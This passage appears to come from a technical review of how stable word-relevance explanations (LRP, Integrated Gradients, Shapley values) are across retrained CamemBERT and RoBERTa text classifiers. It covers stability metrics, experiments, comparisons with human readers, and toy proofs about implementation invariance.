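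Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert (2025), in *Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics*, recommended a different measure, which the thesis calls the mean correlation with the mean explanation (MCWME). It uses Pearson's correlation, which is 1 if the scores in two maps rise and fall together in exact proportion, 0 if they have no linear relationship, and −1 if one falls exactly as the other rises. For one text, the calculation is:

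1. Set aside one model's map.
2. Average the maps of the other m − 1 models, word by word.
3. Compute the correlation between the map set aside and this average.
4. Repeat for every model, and average the m correlations.

Leaving a map out of the average it is compared with prevents it from being correlated with itself. Even random maps would correlate at about 1/√m with an average that included them, where m is the number of models. That is 0.32 for ten models and 0.1 for 100. The 2025 paper sets aside a tenth of the models at a time, while the thesis and Loncour and colleagues set aside one model at a time.

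One reason for comparing each map with an average is that it requires fewer calculations. A hundred models form 4,950 pairs but need only 100 correlations with the mean. The other reason is Bogaert's assumption that readers can take in only one score per word and, when models differ, only the average of those scores. He acknowledges that he has no experiment with readers to support this. Under this assumption, MCWME measures how well the average map represents an individual model's map.

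The m correlations also provide a confidence interval. Correlations cannot exceed 1, so their distribution is often lopsided. Fisher's transformation, F = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)], makes it closer to a normal distribution. If F̄ is the mean of the transformed values and σ is their standard deviation, the interval runs from F̄ − 2σ/√m to F̄ + 2σ/√m. The inverse function, tanh, converts the endpoints back to correlations. For example, with 100 models, F̄ = 0.42 and σ = 0.3, the interval is 0.36 to 0.48 on the transformed scale, or 0.35 to 0.45 as correlations. Two standard errors on each side correspond to about 95.4%, but the 2025 paper calls this a 96% interval and the thesis calls it a 95% interval.

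The interval describes uncertainty about the average over seeds for one text and does not measure how much other texts would differ. It is somewhat approximate because the m correlations all use nearly the same average map, so they are not fully independent. A longer text makes each correlation more precise but may not narrow the interval, because the models may really differ in how close their maps are to the average.

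### Where each measure fails

Bogaert and colleagues use hand-drawn curves to show that SNR and correlation respond to different kinds of disagreement. The invented scores below illustrate the same points with two models and a four-word text. The last column uses the mean of both maps because setting one model aside would leave only one map to average.

| Case | Scores from model 1 | Scores from model 2 | S | N | SNR | Correlation with mean |
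|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shifted | 5, 5, 7, 7 | 1, 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Swapped | 5, 1, 7, 3 | 1, 5, 3, 7 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Shifted less | 4, 4, 6, 6 | 2, 2, 4, 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| More contrast | 4, 4, 10, 10 | 2, 2, 8, 8 | 9 | 1 | 9 | 1.00 |
| One unstable word | 3, 3, 5, 9 | 3, 3, 5, 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 0.41 |

SNR is the same for "shifted" and "swapped" because swapping the two models' scores for the second and fourth words leaves each word's mean and variance unchanged. But the models rank the words identically in "shifted" and very differently in "swapped", and the correlation between them drops from 1 to 0.45.

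Correlation has the opposite weakness of ignoring uniform shifts. It is 1 for both "shifted" and "shifted less", even though the gap between the models is twice as large in the first. People mostly read a shaded text by comparing its words with one another, so a uniform shift probably matters less to them than a change in ranking. This favours correlation as a measure of what a reader would notice.

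SNR also rises with contrast. It is 1 in the "shifted less" case and 9 in the "more contrast" case, although the gap between the two models is 2 for every word in both. Using SNR to judge explanations therefore assumes that a map with more contrast is better, and Bogaert and colleagues doubt that this matches what people find plausible.

In the last row, the models agree completely about three words and disagree only about the fourth, but neither measure shows this. The SNR is the same as when every word varies, and the correlation is close to the one for "swapped".

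An average can also hide groups of models. Suppose half of the models give the scores 4, 2, 2, 0 and the other half give 2, 4, 0, 2. Maps from the same group are identical, and maps from different groups have a correlation of zero. Every map correlates at about 0.71 with the overall mean, but a hundred maps that all differ from one another could produce the same figure. Bogaert plotted 100 explanations of one text in two dimensions and saw no clear groups, but he describes this as a very small analysis.

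### Converting between pairwise and mean correlations

In 2023, before they used MCWME, Bogaert and colleagues joined the maps from 50 models end to end, did the same with the maps from the other 50, and computed the correlation between the two lists. They repeated this for 10,000 different selections. Each score in one list lines up with another model's score for the same word, so the result is essentially a correlation between pairs of models, which is not directly comparable with MCWME.

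The papers give no conversion between the two. The one below is an original derivation, not a published result, and it rests on a simple model of the scores. Suppose that each score is the sum of a part μ(w) that all the models share and an error e(s, w) that depends on the seed:

R(s, w) = μ(w) + e(s, w)

The shared part has variance S across words. The errors have mean zero and variance N, and they are independent of one another and of the shared part.

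Across the words of a long text, each map then has variance S + N. Two models' maps have only the shared part in common, so their covariance is S. Their correlation is

r(pair) = S / (S + N)

The average of the other m − 1 maps contains the same shared part, but averaging reduces the variance of the error to N/(m − 1). The covariance with the map set aside is still S, so

r(mean) = S / √[ (S + N) · (S + N/(m − 1)) ]

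When m is large, the last term almost disappears, and r(mean) is approximately √[S / (S + N)], the square root of r(pair). The correlation with the mean is higher because only one of the two maps is still noisy.

| SNR | Correlation between two models | Correlation with the mean of many models |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 0.64 | 0.39 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
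| 4 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

The same explanations can therefore have a pairwise correlation of 0.15 and an MCWME of nearly 0.4. Someone who compared the two figures directly would wrongly conclude that stability had more than doubled. MCWME also depends on the number of models. At a pairwise correlation of 0.15, the formula gives 0.38 with 100 models but only 0.25 with five, because an average of four maps is still noisy.

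The conversion is only approximate for real maps. If some models give higher scores to every word, the errors within a map are not independent. This would lower the correlation from the 2023 calculation, which pools scores from many models, but would not change MCWME, which treats each map separately. The square-root rule is accurate enough to avoid gross misreadings, but not to determine whether a small difference between two studies is real.

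### Shorter explanations and box plots

Bogaert and colleagues also measure the stability of top-k explanations, because a reader may find a map with a few highlighted words easier to understand than one that shades the whole text. These explanations keep the k highest scores in each map and set the rest to zero. With k = 2, the scores 0.5, 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 become 0.5, 0, 0.3, 0. A binary version also replaces the kept scores with 1, giving 1, 0, 1, 0. The top words are chosen separately for each model, so they may differ between models.

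Computing MCWME for every value of k shows whether the models agree mainly on the most important words or only on the map as a whole. At k = 1 in the binary version, two maps have a correlation of 1 if their top words match and slightly below zero if they do not, so the average pairwise correlation is close to the probability that two models have the same top word.

Signal and noise are unsuitable for comparing different values of k because they change with k even when agreement does not. If every model picked k of the n words at random, the noise in the binary version would be (k/n)(1 − k/n). For a 50-word text, this noise is 0.09 at k = 5 and 0.25 at k = 25, although the choices are equally random. The expected correlation is zero in both cases.

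To find out which words cause the variation, the researchers draw a box plot for each word. The box spans the middle half of the word's scores over all the seeds, with lines for the median and the mean. A narrow box means that the models largely agree about that word. For one 51-word text, Bogaert and colleagues compared fully fine-tuned models with models in which they had trained only the classification head. With k = 7, the head-only models used only 10 different words across all 100 seeds, while the fully fine-tuned models used most of the words in the text, a difference that an average correlation would not show.

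Bogaert and colleagues recommend MCWME for comparing many texts or settings and box plots for examining individual texts, although Bogaert notes that the plots become impractical for long texts. Box plots are not sufficient alone either, because they do not show which scores belong to the same model. The "shifted" and "swapped" cases above would have identical box plots, since each word receives the same two scores in both.

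## What retraining does to relevance propagation explanations

Most experiments on retraining and LRP come from one group at UCLouvain. The researchers always used Chefer and colleagues' version of LRP, but they varied the texts, the task, the part of the model they trained and the way they displayed the scores. Their results therefore show how much the stability of explanations can change while the explanation method stays the same.

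### News and opinion articles

In 2023, Bogaert and colleagues measured how well the relevance maps of retrained CamemBERT models agreed on two passages from news articles, 49 and 51 tokens long. The table gives the average correlation between two models' maps, with confidence intervals in brackets.

| Set of models | Text 1 | Text 2 |
|---|---|---|
| All 200 | 0.15 (0.09 to 0.21) | 0.39 (0.34 to 0.45) |
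| 100 most accurate | 0.15 (0.07 to 0.23) | 0.42 (0.35 to 0.49) |
| 50 most accurate | 0.18 (0.09 to 0.28) | 0.47 (0.38 to 0.55) |
| 50 closest in accuracy | 0.12 (0.01 to 0.25) | 0.34 (0.24 to 0.45) |

By the square-root rule, 0.15 and 0.39 correspond to an MCWME of about 0.39 and 0.62. Every interval excludes zero, so the maps are not random, but one model's map is a poor predictor of another's. Explanations of the second passage are clearly more stable, even though the two passages have the same category and almost the same length, and the same models were used for both. A figure for one text is therefore of little use for predicting the figure for another. Explanations from the 50 most accurate models agree slightly more than those from the other sets on both texts, but the intervals overlap too much to show that more accurate models have more stable explanations.

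For comparison, Bogaert and colleagues trained a much simpler classifier, a logistic regression on 19 features of the text, such as the proportions of adjectives, first-person pronouns, numbers and quotation marks. Training such a model leads to a single solution, so every seed gives the same coefficients and the same map. But the simple model classified only 88.9% of the test articles correctly, compared with at least 93.1% for every CamemBERT model.

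The simple model's map divides each feature's coefficient among the words that have the feature. If adjectives have a coefficient of 0.8 in favour of "opinion" and an article classified as opinion contains four of them, each adjective gets 0.2. A word with several features gets the sum of its shares, and features that favour the other category count as zero. The map cannot show two of the 19 features, vocabulary variety and average word length, because they belong to the whole article. It is therefore not fully faithful, even though it is perfectly stable, so stability alone is no evidence of faithfulness. A mismatch between a model and a word-by-word format also does not make maps unstable if retraining leaves the model unchanged.

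Bogaert and colleagues then used the unstable maps to improve the stable model. For each of ten equivalent CamemBERT models, they explained the predictions on 1,000 test articles and ranked the words by average relevance. They kept words that ranked in the top hundred for at least five models. The news list contained many days of the week and quotation verbs such as "specified" and "added". The opinion list contained evaluative words such as "disaster" and "poor", and discourse markers such as "in short". They turned these patterns into nine new features, including the proportion of quotation verbs and the average concreteness of the words.

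The enriched model reached 89.6% on the original test set, which was not a significant gain. On articles from *Le Soir*, which none of the models had seen in training, its accuracy rose significantly, from 76.8% to 80.6%, although the best CamemBERT model reached 90.5%. So maps that vary a lot for a single text can still contain useful information when averaged over many texts and several models. But the selection rule favoured words on which the models agreed, so the lists do not show how much the models agree overall.

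### When one word decides the category

With real articles, nobody knows which words a correct map should highlight, so in his master's thesis Loncour built a task with a known answer. He took 5,000 ten-word sentences from Wikipedia that contained a first name and made two copies of each, one with the name replaced by "John" and the other with it replaced by "James". He then fine-tuned RoBERTa models to tell the copies apart. RoBERTa is an English model with the same architecture as CamemBERT.

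The copies of each sentence differ only in the name, so a model that classifies them correctly must rely on it. Loncour had considered collecting real sentences about people called John and James instead, but some other words would have been more common in one group than in the other, and a model could have used them as clues.

The MCWME was close to 1 for all 100 sentences that Loncour explained, and the name got the highest score for every model. The name was the only possible clue, so LRP would have misdescribed the models if its maps had highlighted other words, or different words for different seeds. Passing this test does not prove that LRP is faithful, as Bogaert points out, but it does show that retraining does not always make LRP maps unstable. Loncour concludes that the instability for press articles probably comes from the difficulty of the task, not from the method. The test does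 not establish this, because LRP could work well when one word determines the output and still misdescribe models that combine many words.

### Word order, length and full stops

Loncour and colleagues repeated the experiment after shuffling the words of every sentence, in the same way in both copies. The task remained trivial, and all the models still reached 100% accuracy. The maps became slightly less stable, though the values stayed close to 1. The difference was significant for all but one of the 80 sentences compared.

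They suggest that the models pick up small relations between words that are irrelevant to the task, and that these relations appear in LRP explanations through the attention weights. Loncour guesses that a model pre-trained on coherent text looks for connections in incoherent text even when the task doesn't require them. Neither idea has been tested directly.

Loncour also found that explanations were less stable for 50-word texts than for ten-word texts, with confidence intervals overlapping in only 12 of 100 randomly matched pairs. In the long text he examined more closely, the name was still the top word under every model, so the differences came from the other 49 words. He attributes them to small, random scores that LRP gives to irrelevant words.

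Part of this effect may come from the measure itself. Suppose the name has an average score of 1, every other word has an average of 0, and each score varies across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.03. The noise N is then 0.0009 for a text of any length, but the signal S is 0.09 for ten words and only 0.0196 for 50, because the name makes up a smaller share of the longer text. The approximate formula √[S / (S + N)] gives an MCWME of 0.995 for the short text and 0.978 for the long one, even though each word's score varies equally across seeds in both. Comparing the MCWME of texts of different lengths can therefore be misleading when only a few words matter.

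Adding a full stop to every sentence also made the maps less stable, although a full stop carries no information about the name. The last word received more relevance when a full stop followed it, and Loncour found that the difference in average scores was very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 10⁻⁴⁷).

Bogaert and Loncour both cite a 2019 study by Clark and colleagues, which found that attention heads often focus on full stops, commas and separator markers. Clark and colleagues thought heads do this as a way of doing nothing when they have no useful role in a given text. Bogaert adds another possibility, that punctuation activates heads that would otherwise be idle. In either case, the LRP map records activity that doesn't help to decide the category.

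The French maps from seeds 1 and 2 mainly highlighted punctuation, so some of their dark commas may have a similar origin. But punctuation could also be a real clue. Quotation marks, for example, are more typical of news.

### A category defined by an absence

In another version of the task, Loncour and colleagues kept the sentences with "John" and replaced "James" in the others with a random common word. The models still made no mistakes, but they now only had to detect whether "John" was present. For the sentences without a name, where LRP had no deciding word to highlight, the MCWME fell to around 0.7.

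Random maps would have given a value near zero, so the models' maps still had something in common. The words with the highest average relevance tended to be at the beginning and end of the sentence and around the replaced word. Loncour noticed that the replacement often stood out most. In a sentence such as "be is going to the beach tomorrow", the first word obviously doesn't belong, and the models had apparently learned to detect such words, which served as a kind of marker for the category.

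To avoid this, Loncour used 50-word texts and deleted the name without replacing it. The maps no longer concentrated on the gap. The MCWME averaged about 0.6, and the lowest value was 0.45. Deleting a word also shortens the text, which could be a clue, but he considers it a weak one because 50-word texts already vary a lot in token count.

These maps are unstable even though all the models correctly answer a very simple question. Models trained with different seeds may detect that "John" is missing in different ways, but no word-by-word map could show the actual reason for their answer. The agreement between the maps is not very informative either if it comes largely from a tendency to score the first and last words highly. An MCWME of 0.6 or 0.7 therefore does not mean that the models share a reason that a reader could see.

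The news articles also differ by category, though less extremely. Maps were more stable for news than for opinion pieces. Loncour had expected the opposite, because opinion pieces contain more expressive words and punctuation. He suggests that news follows a more standard structure, while an opinion piece may contain many different signs of opinion, any of which could justify the label. The film reviews are consistent with his suggestion about opinion pieces, since positive and negative reviews both contain plenty of evaluative words and he found no clear difference in stability between them.

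### Easier tasks and more stable explanations

Loncour and colleagues also compared two real tasks, separating news from opinion and separating abstracts on the astrophysics of galaxies from abstracts on number theory. They took 5,000 abstracts on each subject from the online repository arXiv. The models classified 99.8% of the abstracts correctly, compared with about 96% of the press articles, and the maps for the abstracts were significantly more stable. Of the three factors the paper examined, word order had the smallest effect, the category a medium one and the task the largest.

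Loncour and colleagues think the explanations are more stable for the abstracts because the two subjects have such different vocabularies. A word like "galaxy" or "prime" can be almost enough to classify an abstract, whereas separating news from opinion depends more on how words relate to each other. The higher accuracy on the abstracts also suggests that the task is easier. But they acknowledge that the abstracts are also shorter, at 148 tokens on average instead of 339, and in English instead of French. The change of language also meant switching the pre-trained model from CamemBERT to RoBERTa. Any of these differences could have contributed to the greater stability.

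By contrast, Loncour's thesis, completed the year before, concludes in its abstract that the difficulty of a task is "decoupled" from the stability of its explanations. For the real texts, he compared the press articles, shortened to at most 100 tokens, with 50-word film reviews from the French website AlloCiné. Both tasks used CamemBERT, so the language and the pre-trained model were the same.

| Task | Accuracy | Stability (MCWME) |
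|---|---|---|
| "John" or "James", ten words | 100% | Close to 1 |
| "John" or a random word, ten words | 100% | About 0.7 for texts without "John" |
| "John" or no name, 50 words | 99% to 100% | About 0.6 for texts without "John" |
| Astrophysics or number theory | 99.8% | Higher than for the press articles |
| News or opinion, shortened | 90.9% | Similar to the film reviews |
| Positive or negative film review | 87.5% | About 0.5 |

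The comparison in the last two rows is weak evidence for decoupling because the accuracies differ by only 3.4 points and both tasks are fairly hard. (The text of the thesis gives about 95% and 85%, a larger gap than in its results table.) A moderate difference in stability could also have gone unnoticed, since there were only 60 texts per task and many intervals overlap.

The models solve the first three artificial tasks almost perfectly, but the stability of their maps ranges from nearly 1 to about 0.6. High accuracy therefore doesn't guarantee stable maps. This doesn't contradict the result for the abstracts, because easier tasks could still have more stable maps on average.

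The results would fit together if stability depended more on how many words could justify the label than on difficulty. When a single word decides the label, retrained models give nearly identical relevance maps. The maps are less stable for abstracts with distinctive vocabularies, and less stable still for texts with many possible clues or none. But nobody has tested this by varying only the number of clues. Loncour suggests studying texts with several marker words.

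### Freezing and quantization

Fine-tuning could change every parameter of the models discussed so far. In *Does a Reduced Fine-Tuning Surface Impact the Stability of the Explanations*, Bogaert and Standaert asked whether explanations become more stable when fine-tuning changes less of the model. They measured how much of the model can change by the number of bits that fine-tuning can alter, and reduced this number in two ways on the news and opinion task.

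The first was to freeze the encoder, which is all of CamemBERT except the classification head. They ran each training article through the pre-trained encoder, took the final vector of the classification token and trained only the head on these vectors. This reduced the number of adjustable bits from 3.5 billion to 18 million. The 100 equivalent models trained with freezing and the 100 trained without it both averaged 96.0% accuracy.

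The second was quantization, which stores many of the model's weights with less precision. With four bits, a weight can take only 16 different values. Bogaert and Standaert tried two common four-bit formats on both the frozen and fully fine-tuned models. Average accuracies stayed between 95.1% and 96.7%.

Bogaert and Standaert explained one short and one long text, and measured the signal and the noise. Freezing significantly reduced the noise, while the signal did not change significantly, so flatter maps do not account for the frozen models' greater stability. Quantization did not reduce the noise, and in the box plots for the short text it tended to make the scores more variable, especially for the frozen models. They conclude that the number of adjustable bits does not predict stability.

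The quantization result is less surprising given that Bogaert and Standaert trained the models at full precision and reduced the precision only afterwards. Each seed had already led to different weights, and rounding those weights does not make the models more alike. The experiment therefore does not show what would happen if the weights had low precision during training. It also does not show whether a model with fewer parameters would be more stable, the test Bogaert and colleagues proposed in 2023.

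Freezing the encoder removes most of the ways the models can diverge. Every frozen model processes a text identically up to the head, so the attention weights are the same. The maps can differ only because different heads send different relevance and gradients back through the encoder. The increase in stability suggests that much of the variation between fully fine-tuned models comes from changes to the encoder. But it does not show whether those changes affect how the models reach their predictions, or whether LRP exaggerates small differences between the models.

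On average, explanations of the frozen models also differed from those of the fully fine-tuned models. In the short text, which reported on a police charge, they gave more relevance to the words for "policemen" and "charged", while explanations of the fully fine-tuned models gave more to the phrase "according to the journalists" at the end. Freezing the encoder to get stable maps would therefore produce explanations of a different kind of classifier, without making explanations of the original one more stable.

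Bogaert and Standaert also warn that freezing the encoder hides the problem more than it solves it, because the encoder itself comes from a single pre-training run. A different seed might have produced a different encoder, and the explanations might vary just as much between the two. In their view, freezing makes sense only if some other method, such as a linguistic analysis, explains the encoder.

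### Models and human readers

People may also point to different words when they justify the same label. Bogaert and colleagues compared this human variation with the variation between retrained models, using ten excerpts of 69 to 129 tokens from Belgian newspapers and news websites. Twenty-six journalism students and 16 other volunteers, all native French speakers, labelled each excerpt as news or opinion and highlighted the words that had led them to this choice. They used three colours to mark words as slightly important, important or very important. The model explanations were LRP maps from 100 CamemBERT models trained with different seeds.

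The ten excerpts came from the 16, out of 60, that all the students had given the same label. The human explanations therefore cover texts whose category was fairly obvious, and people might agree less about harder texts.

To compute an MCWME for the readers, Bogaert and colleagues converted the colours into scores of 0.33, 0.66 and 1, with 0 for words readers had not highlighted. They measured agreement over all the words and on the top word alone. Over all the words, agreement tended to be higher among the models than among the humans, but the humans agreed more on the top word. Agreement was lower on the top word than over all the words for both groups, and the drop was much larger for the models.

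As more words entered the explanation, the models' MCWME levelled off between 0.6 and 0.8 on news and between 0.4 and 0.5 on opinion, whereas humans were slightly more consistent on opinion. All the human readers recognised one excerpt as opinion, though most of the models labelled it as news. The readers' explanations for this excerpt had an MCWME of 0.62, among the highest for humans.

The readers' annotations and the LRP scores also emphasised different kinds of words. Readers marked a few long passages, while the LRP scores were spread over many separate words. In one opinion piece, readers emphasised verbs such as "mock", "worry" and "retaliate". LRP assigned more relevance to connecting words such as "however" and "because", and to the first and last tokens of sentences. So even where humans and models have a similar MCWME, the humans may agree with one another on different words than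 the models do.

Some of the difference in agreement comes from the format. Readers assigned each word one of four levels, counting unmarked as a level, while LRP gives each word a continuous score. Bogaert and colleagues therefore also converted the LRP scores into four levels, in two ways. The linear version divides the range from 0 to 1 into four equal bands. The human-aligned version sets the limits separately for each text, so that each colour covers as many words as it did for the human readers.

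Both conversions increased the models' agreement on the top word and reduced their agreement over all the words. Each change brought the models closer to the humans, and the human-aligned version had the stronger effect. With that version, Bogaert found no significant difference in stability between models and humans for five of the ten excerpts. For the other three news excerpts, the models remained more stable. The last two were harder to interpret because the models disagreed about the label.

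Bogaert and colleagues treat this result with caution, because rounding creates ties, and ties can raise a correlation without any real increase in agreement. Suppose one model gives three words the scores 0.90, 0.85 and 0.10, and another gives them 0.85, 0.90 and 0.10. The models have different top words, so the correlation between their top-word maps is −0.5. When the scores are rounded into four equal bands, the first two words become "very important" in both maps. Bogaert and colleagues handle such ties by treating each tied word as the top word in turn and averaging the results, which raises the correlation to 0.5 even though neither model has changed.

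The smaller gap also means only that the two groups' levels of agreement became more similar. Groups can be equally consistent while highlighting different parts of a text, and the average maps looked almost the same before and after the conversion. Bogaert adds that the conversion makes the explanations less faithful because it discards differences between scores. He also doubts that human-like variation is always desirable, since it might make a set of maps seem more natural but also make them harder to interpret.

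The conversion makes explanations simpler. It improved agreement on the top word by removing detail, but it worsened agreement over the whole text. So even with LRP and the models unchanged, the effect of changing the format depends on whether one compares the top word or the whole text.

### One method, one size of model, one kind of task

All the language models in the experiments had roughly 110 million parameters and the same architecture, and every task was a choice between two categories. Bogaert and colleagues acknowledge that larger models, or models with different pre-training, might use other clues or spread relevance more evenly. None of the experiments included a model that writes text, where an explanation would have to account for a long series of word choices instead of a single label.

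Several results also depend on very few texts. The first correlations and the experiment on freezing used two texts each, and the comparison with humans used ten.

The group found large differences between tasks and categories, and between frozen and fully fine-tuned models. The main limitation for judging whether another method would help is that the group used the same version of LRP for every map of a language model. An MCWME of 0.5 for film reviews could be close to the best any word-by-word method can achieve for those models, or IG might reach 0.8.

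## The argument that richer methods would be more stable

There is a theoretical case for expecting IG and Shapley values to give steadier maps than LRP, and it rests on three premises:

1. Some of the variation between retrained models' maps comes from how each network is wired, not from the function it computes.
2. IG and Shapley values depend only on the function, while LRP scores can also depend on the wiring.
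3. IG averages over a path and Shapley values average over subsets of words, and this averaging evens out local fluctuations in the gradient.

Most of the argument comes from the paper that introduced IG. Sundararajan and colleagues call two networks functionally equivalent if their outputs are equal for every input, and a method implementation invariant if it always gives such networks the same scores. They point out that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent the same function in several ways, and that the initial weights may determine which one training reaches. In their view, this should not affect the scores.

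The relevance that full stops received in the first-name task is at most weak evidence of this kind of variation. The full stops may have slightly changed the models' outputs, and IG would then give them a score anyway.

### Two networks that compute the same function

Two made-up networks show how LRP can depend on wiring. Network A computes x₁ + x₂. Network B computes ReLU(2x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. When neither input is negative, B also computes x₁ + x₂, so both networks output 2 at (1, 1).

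Some versions of LRP pass relevance only along positive contributions, as Chefer and colleagues' version does in linear layers. Under this rule, each input in A contributes 1 and scores 1. In B, the output unit receives 3 from the first hidden unit and −1 from the second, so all of the output's relevance, which is 2, goes to the first hidden unit. That unit received 2 from x₁ and 1 from x₂, so x₁ scores 4/3 and x₂ scores 2/3.

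IG gives (1, 1) for both networks because the gradient is (1, 1) all along the path from (0, 0). Shapley values also give (1, 1), since each input adds 1 to the output whether it is introduced first or second.

More cancellation inside the network makes the difference larger. ReLU(9x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(8x₁) is again the same function on positive inputs, but the positive-only rule gives scores of 1.8 and 0.2. If retraining changed only the amount of cancellation, LRP maps would vary from seed to seed while the function stayed fixed. A and B do differ for negative inputs, but adding −ReLU(−2x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(−x₁) to B makes it equal to A everywhere and leaves its scores at (1, 1) unchanged.

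The difference between A and B disappears if LRP keeps the negative contributions. The hidden units of B then get relevances of 3 and −1, so x₁ scores 2 − 1 = 1 and x₂ scores 1. More generally, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) prove in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* that LRP with the ε rule equals the input multiplied by a modified gradient, in which the ratio f(z)/z replaces the slope of each non-linear function f. For ReLU, the ratio is the same as the slope, 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative. LRP therefore reduces to gradient times input in a network whose only non-linear functions are ReLUs, and the gradient does not depend on wiring.

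*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) gives an earlier proof for piecewise linear functions, with the condition that the calculation includes the network's constant terms. That condition matters in the counterexample Sundararajan and colleagues use against LRP. Their two networks are

f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)),

which have the same output for every input. At (3, 1) the output is 1. If the denominators in the proportional formula leave out the constant, LRP gives (1.5, −0.5) for f and (2, −1) for g. If they include it, LRP gives (3, −1) for both, which is gradient times input. IG gives (1.5, −0.5) for both.

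These proofs don't cover CamemBERT. Its feed-forward blocks use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, whose ratio of output to input at z = 1 (0.84) differs from its slope there (1.08). Its attention layers multiply activations, which Ancona and colleagues exclude, and Chefer and colleagues' rules discard negative contributions. So LRP scores for CamemBERT can depend on wiring, although the toy networks don't show how much.

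For text, IG has a related weakness. Software applies it to embeddings, and the path from the baseline passes through embeddings that don't correspond to any text. Suppose "good" and "very" have one-number embeddings e₁ and e₂, equal to 1 when the word is present and 0 when it is absent. One model computes e₁·e₂ and another e₁²·e₂. They agree on all four possible texts, but IG gives (1/2, 1/2) for the first model and (2/3, 1/3) for the second. IG still meets the formal definition of invariance, because the two functions differ at intermediate points such as e₁ = 0.5. Shapley values with absent words set to zero use only the four texts, and they give each word 1/2 under both models. So two models that give the same output for every text must have the same Shapley values, but their IG scores can differ.

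### What averaging smooths

Invariance alone does not make a method stable. Gradient times input is invariant too, but a small change in the function can change the gradient a great deal. Suppose that retrained models compute

f(x) = x + 0.01 · sin(100x + s),

where s depends on the seed. At x = 1 their outputs differ by at most 0.02. Gradient times input is 1 + cos(100 + s), which can be anything from 0 to 2. IG gives f(1) − f(0), which always lies between 0.98 and 1.02, because the ripples cancel along the path.

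Two models are guaranteed to have similar Shapley values if their outputs are close on the full text and on every partial text. Each Shapley value is a weighted average of differences v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S), with weights that add up to 1. If the outputs differ by at most δ on all of these texts, each difference changes by at most 2δ from one model to the other, and so does the Shapley value.

With more than one input, IG has no such guarantee. Take the functions

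x₁ + x₂ + 0.01 · sin(100(x₁ − x₂)) and x₁ + x₂ − 0.01 · sin(100(x₁ − x₂)).

The two functions' outputs never differ by more than 0.02. On the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), x₁ equals x₂ and the ripple is zero, but its slope across the line is not. The ripple adds 1 to the gradient for x₁ and subtracts 1 from the gradient for x₂ in the first function, and does the reverse in the second. IG averages gradients along this line, which removes fluctuations along the line but not across it, so it gives (2, 0) for the first function and (0, 2) for the second. Every Shapley value stays within 0.01 of 1.

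Real networks are unlikely to have ripples this regular. Still, when Ancona and colleagues compared attribution maps of photographs, the maps from gradient-based methods, including IG, varied more between neighbouring pixels than the maps made by covering parts of the image. This variation was within one trained network, so it only suggests what might happen across seeds.

LRP also does some averaging. Ancona and colleagues note that for the activation functions ReLU and tanh, the ratio f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. The same is true of any function that is zero at zero, including GELU. The ε rule therefore replaces a local slope with an average one at every unit, whereas IG averages the gradient of the whole network. We can't tell from the formulas which of the two evens out more of the variation between retrained language models.

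### Models that agree only on labels

The most serious gap in the argument is that implementation invariance guarantees something only about functionally equivalent models, and the models in the retraining studies are equivalent in a much looser sense. Bogaert and colleagues explicitly distinguish the two kinds of equivalence. Their models have similar accuracies and give the concordant texts the same label.

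For example, suppose a review counts as positive when the output is above zero. One model computes x₁ + 0.2x₂ and another computes 0.2x₁ + x₂, so they give the same label to all four combinations of the two words. For a review with both words, IG and Shapley values give (1, 0.2) under the first model and (0.2, 1) under the second, so the maps have a correlation of −1. An invariant method has to reflect this difference, because the functions differ.

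The literature sometimes blurs the distinction. *Towards Faithful Explanations for Text Classification* (2023) describes a test of implementation invariance that compares models trained from different initial weights. It takes the top quarter of the words in each map, then divides the number of words two of these sets share by the number that appear in either. The result was between 0.33 and 0.44 for pairs of ordinarily trained models, and between 0.41 and 0.56 for models trained with the paper's own procedure, REGEX. Random choices would give about 0.14. Nothing ensured that these models computed the same function, so low overlap doesn't prove that the explanation method violates invariance. The improvement came with a change in training, while the attention-based method of scoring words stayed the same.

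A defender can reply that the argument does not require identical functions. If variation comes partly from wiring and partly from real differences between functions, an invariant method removes the first part and keeps the second. How much this helps depends on the share that comes from wiring. For the second of the two news passages that Bogaert and colleagues examined, the LRP maps of two models had an average correlation of 0.39, which corresponds to a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.64. If half the noise came from wiring and a new method removed only that half, the correlation would rise to 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.5) = 0.56. If only a tenth came from wiring, it would rise to 0.42, a difference that would be hard to detect with a few texts. Experiments with LRP alone cannot separate the two parts.

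The guarantee for Shapley values helps less than it might seem to, because it requires the two models to give similar outputs on every partial text, while concordance only requires them to give the full text the same label. Two models can both label an article as news, one with 99% confidence and the other with 60%, and still disagree completely about fragments of it.

### Estimation noise in Shapley values

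Exact Shapley values take too much computation for texts of ordinary length, so researchers estimate them by sampling, which adds variation unrelated to training. Yang, Yin and colleagues (2023) measured this variation in *Efficient Shapley Values Estimation by Amortization for Text Classification*. Using one fine-tuned BERT model, a close relative of CamemBERT, they estimated the Shapley values for 500 restaurant reviews five times, changing only the random draws. The table compares pairs of runs.

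| Estimation method | Rank correlation | Shared words in the top five | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP, 200 samples | 0.16 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Kernel SHAP, 2,000 samples | 0.37 | 2.5 | 33 |
| Kernel SHAP, 8,000 samples | 0.63 | 3.7 | 123 |
| 25 random orders of the words | 0.84 | 3.4 | 184 |

With 200 samples, a common choice among researchers, two explanations of the same prediction by the same model shared about one of their top five words. Agreement was worse for longer texts and had already dropped clearly at 20 tokens. Yang and colleagues think this is because short phrases can strongly affect the label. A longer text contains more phrases, so a random sample is less likely to include any particular one.

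Noise of this size could hide a real gain in stability. In the simple model of scores from the section on measurement, let M be the variance of the estimation noise, independent of everything else. The correlation between two models' maps becomes

S / (S + N + M) = [S / (S + N)] · [(S + N) / (S + N + M)].

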